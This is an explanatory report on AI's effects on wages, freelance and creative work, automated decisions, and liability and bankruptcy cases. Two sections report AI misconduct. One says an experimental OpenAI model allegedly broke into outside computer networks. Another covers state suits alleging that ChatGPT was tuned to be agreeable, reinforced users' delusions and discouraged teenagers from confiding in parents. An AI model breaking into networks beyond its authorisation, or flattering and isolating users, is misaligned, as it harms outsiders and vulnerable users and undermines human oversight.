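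The investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026). It found that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no effect on employment. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The reduction in wage growth was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% among service workers, with no significant effect among top earners.

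If these figures are right, employers are keeping most of what AI adds and low earners are worse off as a result. But a 24% loss for service workers is hard to accept when payroll and tax records show so little effect. Low-paid workers also received unusually large pay rises during the labour shortage of 2021–22, so comparing occupations before and after 2023 can make the end of that boom look like an effect of AI.

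Some workers may gain by changing occupation. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to do so after 2022, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The 12 points don't measure the effect of chatbots, because people who switch to better-paid occupations usually earn more with or without AI. Too few users switched to raise users' average earnings.

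### Which groups are most exposed

Young workers are not the most exposed age group. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for about 66% of all jobs in the dashboard's sample and about 57% of the jobs held by 22 to 25-year-olds in the main payroll study. Young workers have lost more because they depend on new hiring, and perhaps because AI can do more of the tasks given to junior staff.

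Women are more exposed to AI than men at every age. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, 65% of women and about 51% of men work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In the most exposed fifth, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release and young men's by 2.5%. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment grew by 1.3% a year and young men's by 2.7%. Most of the difference linked to AI therefore comes from which occupations women work in, and much less from how employers treat women and men in the same group of occupations.

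Racial differences in exposure roughly follow differences in access to office work. Rakesh Kochhar of the Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that 24% of Asian workers in the United States were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 20% of white, 15% of Black and 13% of Hispanic workers. Black workers are still overrepresented in some exposed jobs, such as customer service, as are women. There is little evidence yet on whether AI has reduced employment more for one racial group than for another.

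### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

American employers announced more than 150,000 job cuts in October 2025, the most for any October in over two decades. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) puts the number blamed on AI at about 50,000. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm that counts these announcements, listed about 31,000 for October and 48,000 for the first ten months of the year, so the paper's figure is close to the ten-month total. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI were about 0.3% of all layoffs and discharges over those ten months.

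The reasons employers give for layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. By crediting AI, a company can present job cuts to investors as a sign of efficiency instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring, which critics call "AI washing". Amazon's case is hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its office workforce. The company then cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 and said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*.

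Announcements can also understate AI's effect, since a firm that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce. Economists who studied unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. The BLS flagged 18 occupations as exposed, which together have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). If they had grown at the same rate as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs.

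In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, conducted for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of American workers would be about five million people, but the estimate rests on fewer than 40 answers. Workers may not know why their employer let them go, and applicants could not know that AI was the reason a company never advertised a job.

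### Executives' forecasts of mass job loss

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu predicted a much smaller economic effect, with AI adding less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or about 0.7% in total. Humlum and Vestergaard cite these two predictions as opposite ends of the debate.

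The payroll data are the closest test of the first half of Amodei's forecast. The shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations grew by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach 50% in about 2033, three years after the latest date he gave. This calculation shows how much hiring would have to worsen to meet his forecast. It is not a prediction, because AI is improving quickly and the shortfall could grow faster.

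If half of the young workers in exposed occupations in the ADP sample lost their jobs and found no others, total employment in the sample would fall by only about 2%. Older people also hold some entry-level jobs, but unemployment of 10–20% would still require heavy losses among experienced workers, whose employment in exposed occupations has been growing.

Amodei's company sells the technology, so his prediction that it will replace office workers also promotes it to employers. But a warning of mass unemployment invites regulation and public hostility, so his self-interest is not enough to judge whether he is right. The weakness of Acemoglu's estimate is that it relies on early studies of how much time chatbots saved on a limited set of tasks, and AI systems now do many tasks that those studies left out.

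## Competition from AI output in creative and freelance work

Most freelance writers, translators and illustrators are not on a payroll, so payroll records don't show when clients stop commissioning them. AI output can cut creative workers' income in three ways. A client who used to buy product descriptions or logos may make them with a chatbot. Clients who still hire may offer less because they know the work has become faster. Writers and musicians who sell to the public may lose sales because the large number of new works makes each one harder to find.

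AI-written books can reduce other authors' income even if book prices don't fall. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, pays authors per page read from a fund that Amazon sets each month. If AI-written books take a fifth of the reading and the fund stays the same, total payments to other authors fall by a fifth.

### Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT

Records from freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr let economists compare short-term work before and after ChatGPT's release. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, the writing group's monthly jobs fell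 by 2% and its monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the other group. Designers and illustrators had similar relative declines, of 2.1% and 5.2%, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

The 2% probably understates the loss. Most freelancers start no job in a typical month, so the economists converted the job counts with a formula that allows zeros, and a change of 0.02 on that scale is not a 2% change in jobs. They also estimated that the chance of a writer getting any new job in a month fell by about a tenth, and that those who did get work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these estimates imply roughly 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

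Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that clients' posts for freelance writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but freelancers faced more competition for them.

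Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review a study in which Ole Teutloff and others analysed about 3 million freelance job posts up to September 2023. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI can replace fell 20–50% below its earlier trend. Posts for "about us" web pages fell by more than half, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. Demand for machine-learning skills grew by 24%, and demand for chatbot developers nearly tripled.

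More recent figures are weaker evidence of AI's effect. According to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, Upwork posts for writing fell by 32% in 2025 and posts for translation by 20%. But posts for IT and networking fell by 27%, and legal and sales work declined too, so some of the fall may reflect a general decline on Upwork.

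### Top-rated freelancers

Hui and colleagues tested six measures of freelancers' quality, including past earnings, client ratings and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no evidence that any of them protected freelancers from the decline. The best freelancers may even have lost more, though many of those estimates are imprecise. One possible reason is that they charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared.

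*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period, using data on 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. It estimated how well each worker's profile and hourly rate predicted their number of contracts. In the job categories most exposed to AI, self-descriptions, credentials and reputation together became 7.8% less important as predictors, relative to unexposed categories, and price became 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers. These shifts were modest but grew over time. Overall demand in exposed fields fell 7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The data exclude workers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, so the real losses may be larger.

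Skill did help designers on a contest platform that introduced an automatic logo maker. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that many lower-tier designers left, while higher-tier ones carried on in more complex contests. Skilled people are probably safer selling a service that AI doesn't offer than selling a better version of one it does.

### What platform studies can say about a profession

A platform study can show that clients are buying less of one kind of short, separate task than they otherwise would, but not what has happened to writing or illustration as a profession. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that platforms cover a small part of the labour market and leave out most work done in teams. Hui and colleagues cannot tell whether freelancers who lost jobs on Upwork found clients elsewhere, or how much of the change came from clients rather than freelancers.

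Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings in Danish records for 11 exposed occupations, including journalism, by the end of 2024. This is consistent with the platform studies, because an employer can stop buying single articles without dismissing a journalist who also interviews people and checks facts. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui's team argues that AI can do some of a worker's tasks but cannot yet replace the worker, so early effects may not appear in ordinary employment statistics.

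Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, calls platforms an early warning for the wider economy. The decline in hiring of young office workers is consistent with that view, but platforms cannot show how far or how fast the effect will spread.

### Clients who do the work themselves

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines spending by freelancers' clients. Stevens works for Ramp, an expense-management company that can see what its business customers pay to freelance platforms and AI developers. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025. Among the firms that had relied most on freelance platforms, each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents of additional spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. For the next most reliant group, the increase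 was 30 cents.

It is unclear how many firms would have stopped hiring freelancers anyway, since many need one only for a single project. The firms that relied most on platforms had also spent unusually large amounts in late 2021, so part of their later cut may be a return to normal spending. The three-cent figure excludes the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting the results. AI is clearly much cheaper than the freelancers these firms used to hire, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

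*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can thrive together. They still found that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all posts in the two years to early 2025. Only 43 of 63 kinds of work fit a pattern of substitution, in which work that people often do in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work they seldom do in ChatGPT gained share, so substitution explains only part of the change. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole platform, but total posts were falling, so a category could gain share while offering less work than before.

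### Why freelancers adopt tools that shrink their market

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 expected it to replace other people, such as beginners, those who do basic tasks or those in other fields.

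One designer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charge one, two or three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. Another freelancer said that when she asks clients why they offer less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can lower the price with this threat without actually using AI.

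Hasan calls this situation the "adoption bind". Each freelancer still has a reason to adopt AI. Suppose a designer needs four hours to make a logo, and AI cuts that to one.

| Who uses AI | Price per logo | Logos she sells a week | Her income | Her hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 | 10 | $200 | 40 |
| Only she does | $16 | 20 | $320 | 20 |
| Only her rivals do | $8 | 5 | $40 | 20 |
| Everybody | $8 | 15 | $120 | 15 |

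The designer earns more with AI whatever her rivals do, but if everybody adopts it, her income falls from $200 to $120. Her hourly pay rises from $5 to $8, so she loses overall only if she cannot find enough other work for the 25 hours she saves. Clients gain because they pay $120 for 15 logos instead of $200 for 10.

Only three of Hasan's 30 participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews show how this pressure could arise but not how common it is. Most participants were students, whom Hasan recruited through personal contacts and Facebook groups.

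Translators went through a similar change before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly hired them to correct machine drafts and paid less than for new translations. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this pay is too low because correcting a fluent but wrong draft can take more care than translating from scratch. He expects writers and programmers to be paid less in the same way.

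The measured losses in translation came mostly from less work rather than lower prices. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study which found that Google Translate's spread from one language pair to the next cut routine translation jobs on a freelance platform by 13–20%, while prices hardly changed and creative translation was unaffected. Another study they review found that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more and earned more.

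### Self-published novels

The best sales evidence on the flood of new works comes from books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full texts through AI-detection software and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

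| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text sold less than the others on average, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. These shares cover preorders and each book's first 90 days on sale.

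The paper's most striking numbers start from a very low base, because its sample contains no books from before 2023. In early 2026, about 19 times as many books were selling each quarter as in early 2023, yet together they earned only about nine times as much. The catalogue grew 38-fold, and it would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Average revenue per book would also have fallen as the catalogue aged, because most books sell best when they are new.

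A better test compares each year's new books over the same launch period. Revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, so the decline was not just due to low-earning AI books lowering the average. Human authors did worst in the genres with the most AI books, especially where many titles were on Kindle Unlimited. In fantasy and horror, which AI reached last, human authors' revenue per book rose by 35%.

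This is the kind of evidence on market dilution that Judge Chhabria said the authors suing Meta had not offered. It does not prove that AI caused the fall, because the genres also differ in other ways. By the paper's figures, roughly two-fifths of the releases beyond the steady pace contained no detected AI text, so some of the competition came from other human authors, unless the software missed AI text in their books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, but warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced.

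### Music, stock images and news

In music, measured losses are small so far, but forecast losses are large. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made. They attracted only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged most of those streams fraudulent. Streaming services mostly divide royalties by share of streams, so AI tracks could have diverted little of the money. Worldwide revenue from recorded music grew by 4.8% in 2024, according to the industry body IFPI. A forecast commissioned by CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties and want AI developers to pay for the works they train on, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Streaming figures are also a poor measure of the effect on composers of background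 music for advertisements and videos, whose clients can generate a track themselves.

The economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. Many more images went on sale and buyers bought more, but artists who did not use AI supplied fewer images and some left the marketplace. Buyers gained from the wider choice, while the artists who left lost a source of income.

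News publishers lose money when readers get the answer from an AI summary and don't open the article. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. Google adds summaries to some kinds of questions more often than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

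Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, surveyed its members and found that their traffic from Google fell by a median of 10% in May and June 2025 compared with a year earlier. The fall was 7% for news publishers. In a survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, media executives, who had already seen their traffic fall, forecast that search traffic would drop by about 43% within three years.

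### What surveys of creators measure

The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in early 2024, and about 800 replied. Just over a third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The survey is poor evidence of how much work these professions have lost, because members who had lost work were probably more likely to reply, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them.

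The British government's consultation on copyright and AI is even less representative of creators. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) report in *Dream Machine* that 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations that replied through its website wanted developers to license all the work they use, while 3% backed the government's preferred opt-out system. These figures cover only people and organisations that chose to reply, and they measure opinions about the law rather than earnings. Woodbridge and O'Hare also cite a survey by Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, in which 86% of 16,000 creators used generative AI in their work. Like Hasan's freelancers, many creators may both use AI and want developers to pay for the work that trained it.

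### Creators and buyers who gain

Some freelancers have earned more since AI arrived. Upwork told Axios that freelancers who do substantial coding were earning 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022 (*AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). US consumer prices rose by about 8% over the same period, so the real gain was closer to 3%. Stephany reports that freelancers who use AI skills earn about 40% more than comparable ones who do not. Such comparisons can miss differences in talent or ambition, so learning to use AI would probably raise a typical freelancer's income by less than that.

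Chin and colleagues found that clients offered fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others of the same kind. The hourly rates they offered were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours. AI has therefore created larger projects for some freelancers but has barely raised the hourly rates they are offered.

AI also lets some authors publish more. Of the 385 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample who released further books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. The most successful author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission.

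Readers gain more choice, but how much more is unclear. The best-selling AI books shared more rare phrases with existing books than the best-selling human ones did, so they may add less variety than the number of titles suggests. Revenue per copy in the book sample rose by about a fifth, which gives no sign that readers paid less. No book disclosed its use of AI, so readers could not take it into account when they chose.

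*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models how more choice could leave buyers worse off, because each additional AI work makes everything else harder to find. In the model, AI takes over the cheap end of the market, the best creators keep customers who will pay for quality, and those in the middle disappear because their work is only slightly better than AI's. If the clutter bothers buyers enough, cheaper production makes society worse off. But the researchers chose settings under which some human creators survive and others do not, so their simulation cannot show how many would survive in reality.

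### What strikes and union contracts have secured

American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios could not treat AI text as source material, because doing so could have reduced a writer's credit and pay. Studios had to tell writers if material they gave them came from AI, and could not force writers to use AI. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the union reserved the right to challenge such training.

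Actors struck for 118 days the same year, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face or voice. A studio needed the actor's consent and generally had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. For performers that AI invents, the studio only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The weaker rule became important in September 2025, when a company presented an AI-generated actress, Tilly Norwood, at an event in Zurich. SAG-AFTRA objected that the character was made by a program trained on real performers' work.

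Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024 and approved a new contract a year later. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent during a strike so that a company cannot replace them with their own replicas.

These contracts give performers and writers more control over how studios use AI, but they do not require studios to make as many films or games as before. They also cover only work under union agreements. American competition law generally treats freelancers who agree on minimum prices as businesses fixing prices, so independent illustrators cannot bargain with their clients as unions do. Freelancers can keep an informal minimum like the Bangladeshi designers' $5 rule, but it lasts only until somebody accepts less.

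## People affected by AI they did not choose

A freelance writer who loses work to AI still sells to clients who can choose between her and a chatbot. Job applicants, tenants, patients and benefit claimants have less say, because an employer, landlord, insurer or government agency buys a system and uses it on them. Victims of fraud or fake sexual images may have no dealings with anyone who bought the system. In all these cases, one party gets the savings or the result it wanted, while others bear many of the errors and abuses. People who live near a data centre are in a similar position, because they breathe its exhaust.

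### Why a buyer tolerates errors

Suppose a benefits agency buys software to look for fraud in 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, it flags 4,950 honest claims and only 900 fraudulent ones, so 85% of the flagged claims are honest. A caseworker could catch these mistakes by checking every flagged claim, at $60 each, while each false accusation would cost an honest person $2,000 in debts, late fees and lost time.

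| | Agency skips the check | Agency checks every flag |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations | 4,950 | 0 |
| Cost of checking to the agency | $0 | $351,000 |
| Loss to honest claimants | $9.9 million | $0 |

The agency saves $351,000 by skipping the check, and claimants lose 28 times as much. A shop that made such mistakes would lose customers, but claimants can't take their claims to another agency.

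### Nurses who work through apps

Apps such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev offer nurses single shifts in hospitals and nursing homes. According to the AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026), many of these apps use automated systems to set the pay for a shift, pick the worker and score her performance. A worker who cancels or declines shifts can lose standing and get fewer offers. On some apps workers bid for a shift, and the lowest bid wins.

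Wells and Ustek Spilda (2024) interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants for an earlier study, also called *Uber for Nursing*. If a hospital cancels a CareRev shift more than two hours before it starts, the nurse gets nothing, even if she has already arranged childcare. The hospital no longer pays for staff it turns out not to need, and the nurse risks losing a shift's pay instead.

The effect on pay is less clear. The gig nursing assistants in the study reported an average of $22 an hour and the gig nurses $59, while employees nationally averaged $18.33 and $45.42, but the study's 29 interviews are too few to show what is typical. Most of these apps treat workers as independent contractors, who must also pay the employer's half of payroll tax, about $1.60 an hour for an assistant. ShiftKey's fees, which were due to reach $7 a shift, would take nearly another dollar an hour over an eight-hour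 shift. That leaves the assistant a little over $1 an hour ahead of an employee, and she still has to buy uniforms and cover her own health insurance and sick days. The gap for nurses is almost $14 an hour, so many of them probably come out ahead.

Contractor status explains more of these losses than AI does. ShiftMed also advertises AI scheduling, but it employs its workers and gives them basic labour rights. Software does make it easy to vary pay between workers, and two nurses can earn different amounts for the same hour in the same hospital. Wells and Ustek Spilda suggest that apps may also base offers on a nurse's debts, but they don't document a case of this. Hospitals like variable pay because it saves money. One administrator told researchers that without it the hospital would probably raise pay for everyone who picked up a shift.

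Patients did not choose the apps either. Nurses told Wells and Ustek Spilda that they worked in unfamiliar wards without any training there. This could plausibly harm patients, but so could leaving the shift unfilled, and the interviews don't show which is worse.

In 2025 New York classified nursing apps as staffing agencies, requiring them to register, report wages and stop treating nurses as contractors. Clipboard Health, Nursa and KARE then left the state, according to *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare*. The rules protected nurses who still had agency work, but nurses who preferred the apps lost an option.

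### Claimants and patients

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud and did little to check its findings. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and often treated them as fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. The agency then demanded that people repay their benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

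Michigan later reviewed the accusations and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022, nine years after the first accusations, agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

MiDAS followed fixed rules, so its error rate is not evidence of how accurate current AI is. The case still shows how much harm an agency can do by automating accusations, and that involving staff only partly fixes the problem. Staff may have trusted the software's suspicions too readily, although they also handled different cases from those that were fully automated.

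A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth probably overstates the error rate of nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The suit alleges that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because patients win nine in ten appeals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials is probably lower. UnitedHealth says the program does not decide coverage. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients appealed only about 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers denied, and won more than four in five of those appeals. An insurer therefore keeps the savings from most wrong denials, whether a person or a program made them.

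### Fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes (computer-made imitations) of senior colleagues. The company that made the software may have earned a small subscription fee, or nothing if the program was free. Nobody knows the total cost of such frauds. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024, but criminals would have stolen much of that without AI.

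Fake sexual images mostly harm women and girls. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, urged technology companies to reduce the spread of such images, according to Law360. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. The group based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images, so the total is uncertain, but even a much lower total would be alarming.

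AI can also harm outsiders unintentionally. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks, including that of the AI company Hugging Face. Fifteen states have demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI stood to gain from the experiment, while other companies had to deal with the break-ins.

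### The state suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

People's choice to use ChatGPT is good evidence that they gain from it only if they understand the risks. On 14 October 2026 eight states separately sued OpenAI, arguing that users had been misled about those risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits, by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, share lawyers and long identical passages.

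Eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. If these claims are true, the harm extends to people who never used ChatGPT. Florida is investigating ChatGPT's role in a shooting in April 2025 and a later homicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave only factual answers available from public sources, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

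The states are relying on consumer protection law. In many states, an attorney general can win penalties by proving that a company misled its customers, without proving that its product caused a particular death. Such suits can be expensive. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety with nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But penalties usually go to the state, so an injured user may still need to sue separately.

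OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures are evidence against the claim that ChatGPT is generally bad for teenagers, but not against the claim that it endangers a small minority, because a few very heavy users hardly change an average. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate indicates how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it has harmed, since many people have such thoughts without ever using a chatbot.

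### How liability moves costs back

Liability gives a deployer a reason to count other people's losses. Suppose the benefits agency had to pay $2,000 to each falsely accused person who wins a case. If more than about 3.5% of the falsely accused won, checking every flag would be cheaper than not checking. Liability doesn't make checking worthwhile when fewer win because most never learn that software judged them, cannot prove it, or have lost too little to interest a lawyer.

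Companies that use AI software and the developers that sell it can blame each other for harm, but American courts have begun to let people sue both. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, denied wrongdoing but paid about $2.3 million in 2024 to settle claims that its scores were unfair to Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. The same year, a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, could be liable as the employers' agent. The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to test software they sell but don't use themselves.

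Lawsuits over chatbots rely partly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. In May 2025 a Florida judge let such a claim against Character.AI proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Families still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death, which is hard when the teenager was already unwell.

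Liability works worst for fraud and sexual deepfakes because the culprit is often abroad, unable to pay or impossible to identify. Anyone can also download some image generators and run them without the developer's knowledge. Since May 2026, US law has required websites to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. The websites pay for the removal, but victims have to find the images first.

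Insurance can make a developer pay for harm in advance. If a chatbot with 10 million users causes one $5 million claim a year, the annual premium would be about 50 cents per user plus the insurer's costs, and the developer of a safer chatbot would pay less. But insurers need enough past claims to estimate the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to ordinary business policies. A firm without cover has to pay from its own assets, which may be worth little by the time a victim wins in court.

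### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played friends, lovers and fictional characters. After teenagers died by suicide or suffered psychological harm, families sued the company and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the suits.

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed legal and regulatory problems as well as high costs. It was losing $8–9 million a month, mostly because computing cost far more than subscriptions and advertisements brought in, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At that rate, it would probably have run out of money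 even without the lawsuits.

Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company. When the voice generator Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, a judge paused a suit by voice actors who said it had trained on their voices without proper permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's assets then go on sale, and its creditors divide the money. Lenders with collateral and the professionals who run the case are paid first, and injured people usually share what is left with other creditors. Suppose a sale raises $45 million, lenders and professionals take $25 million, and the remaining claims total $100 million. A family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million, unless insurance or another defendant paid more.

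An investment firm's new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won Character.AI's app with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November requires the judge to find that the company has no liability for past conversations. That protection probably makes a buyer willing to pay more, which helps creditors, but it also lets the app continue under an owner that the injured families cannot sue for what happened before the sale.

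Users had a stake in the sale too, because their chats were among the assets. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block it, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

Families who could also sue Google were better placed than people with claims only against Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology, rehire its founders and buy out its investors. The investors got their money two years before the company told a court it could not pay its debts.

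### Duties to explain decisions

People cannot challenge a decision if they don't know how a company reached it. EU data protection law gives them a right to human review of many fully automated decisions with serious effects. After an automated credit check, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. The right to an explanation makes an error easier to find, but the customer still has to spend time pursuing it.

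New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial systems, according to Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype*. An auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The ratio can show a disparity, but not whether the tool rejected people who could have done the job.

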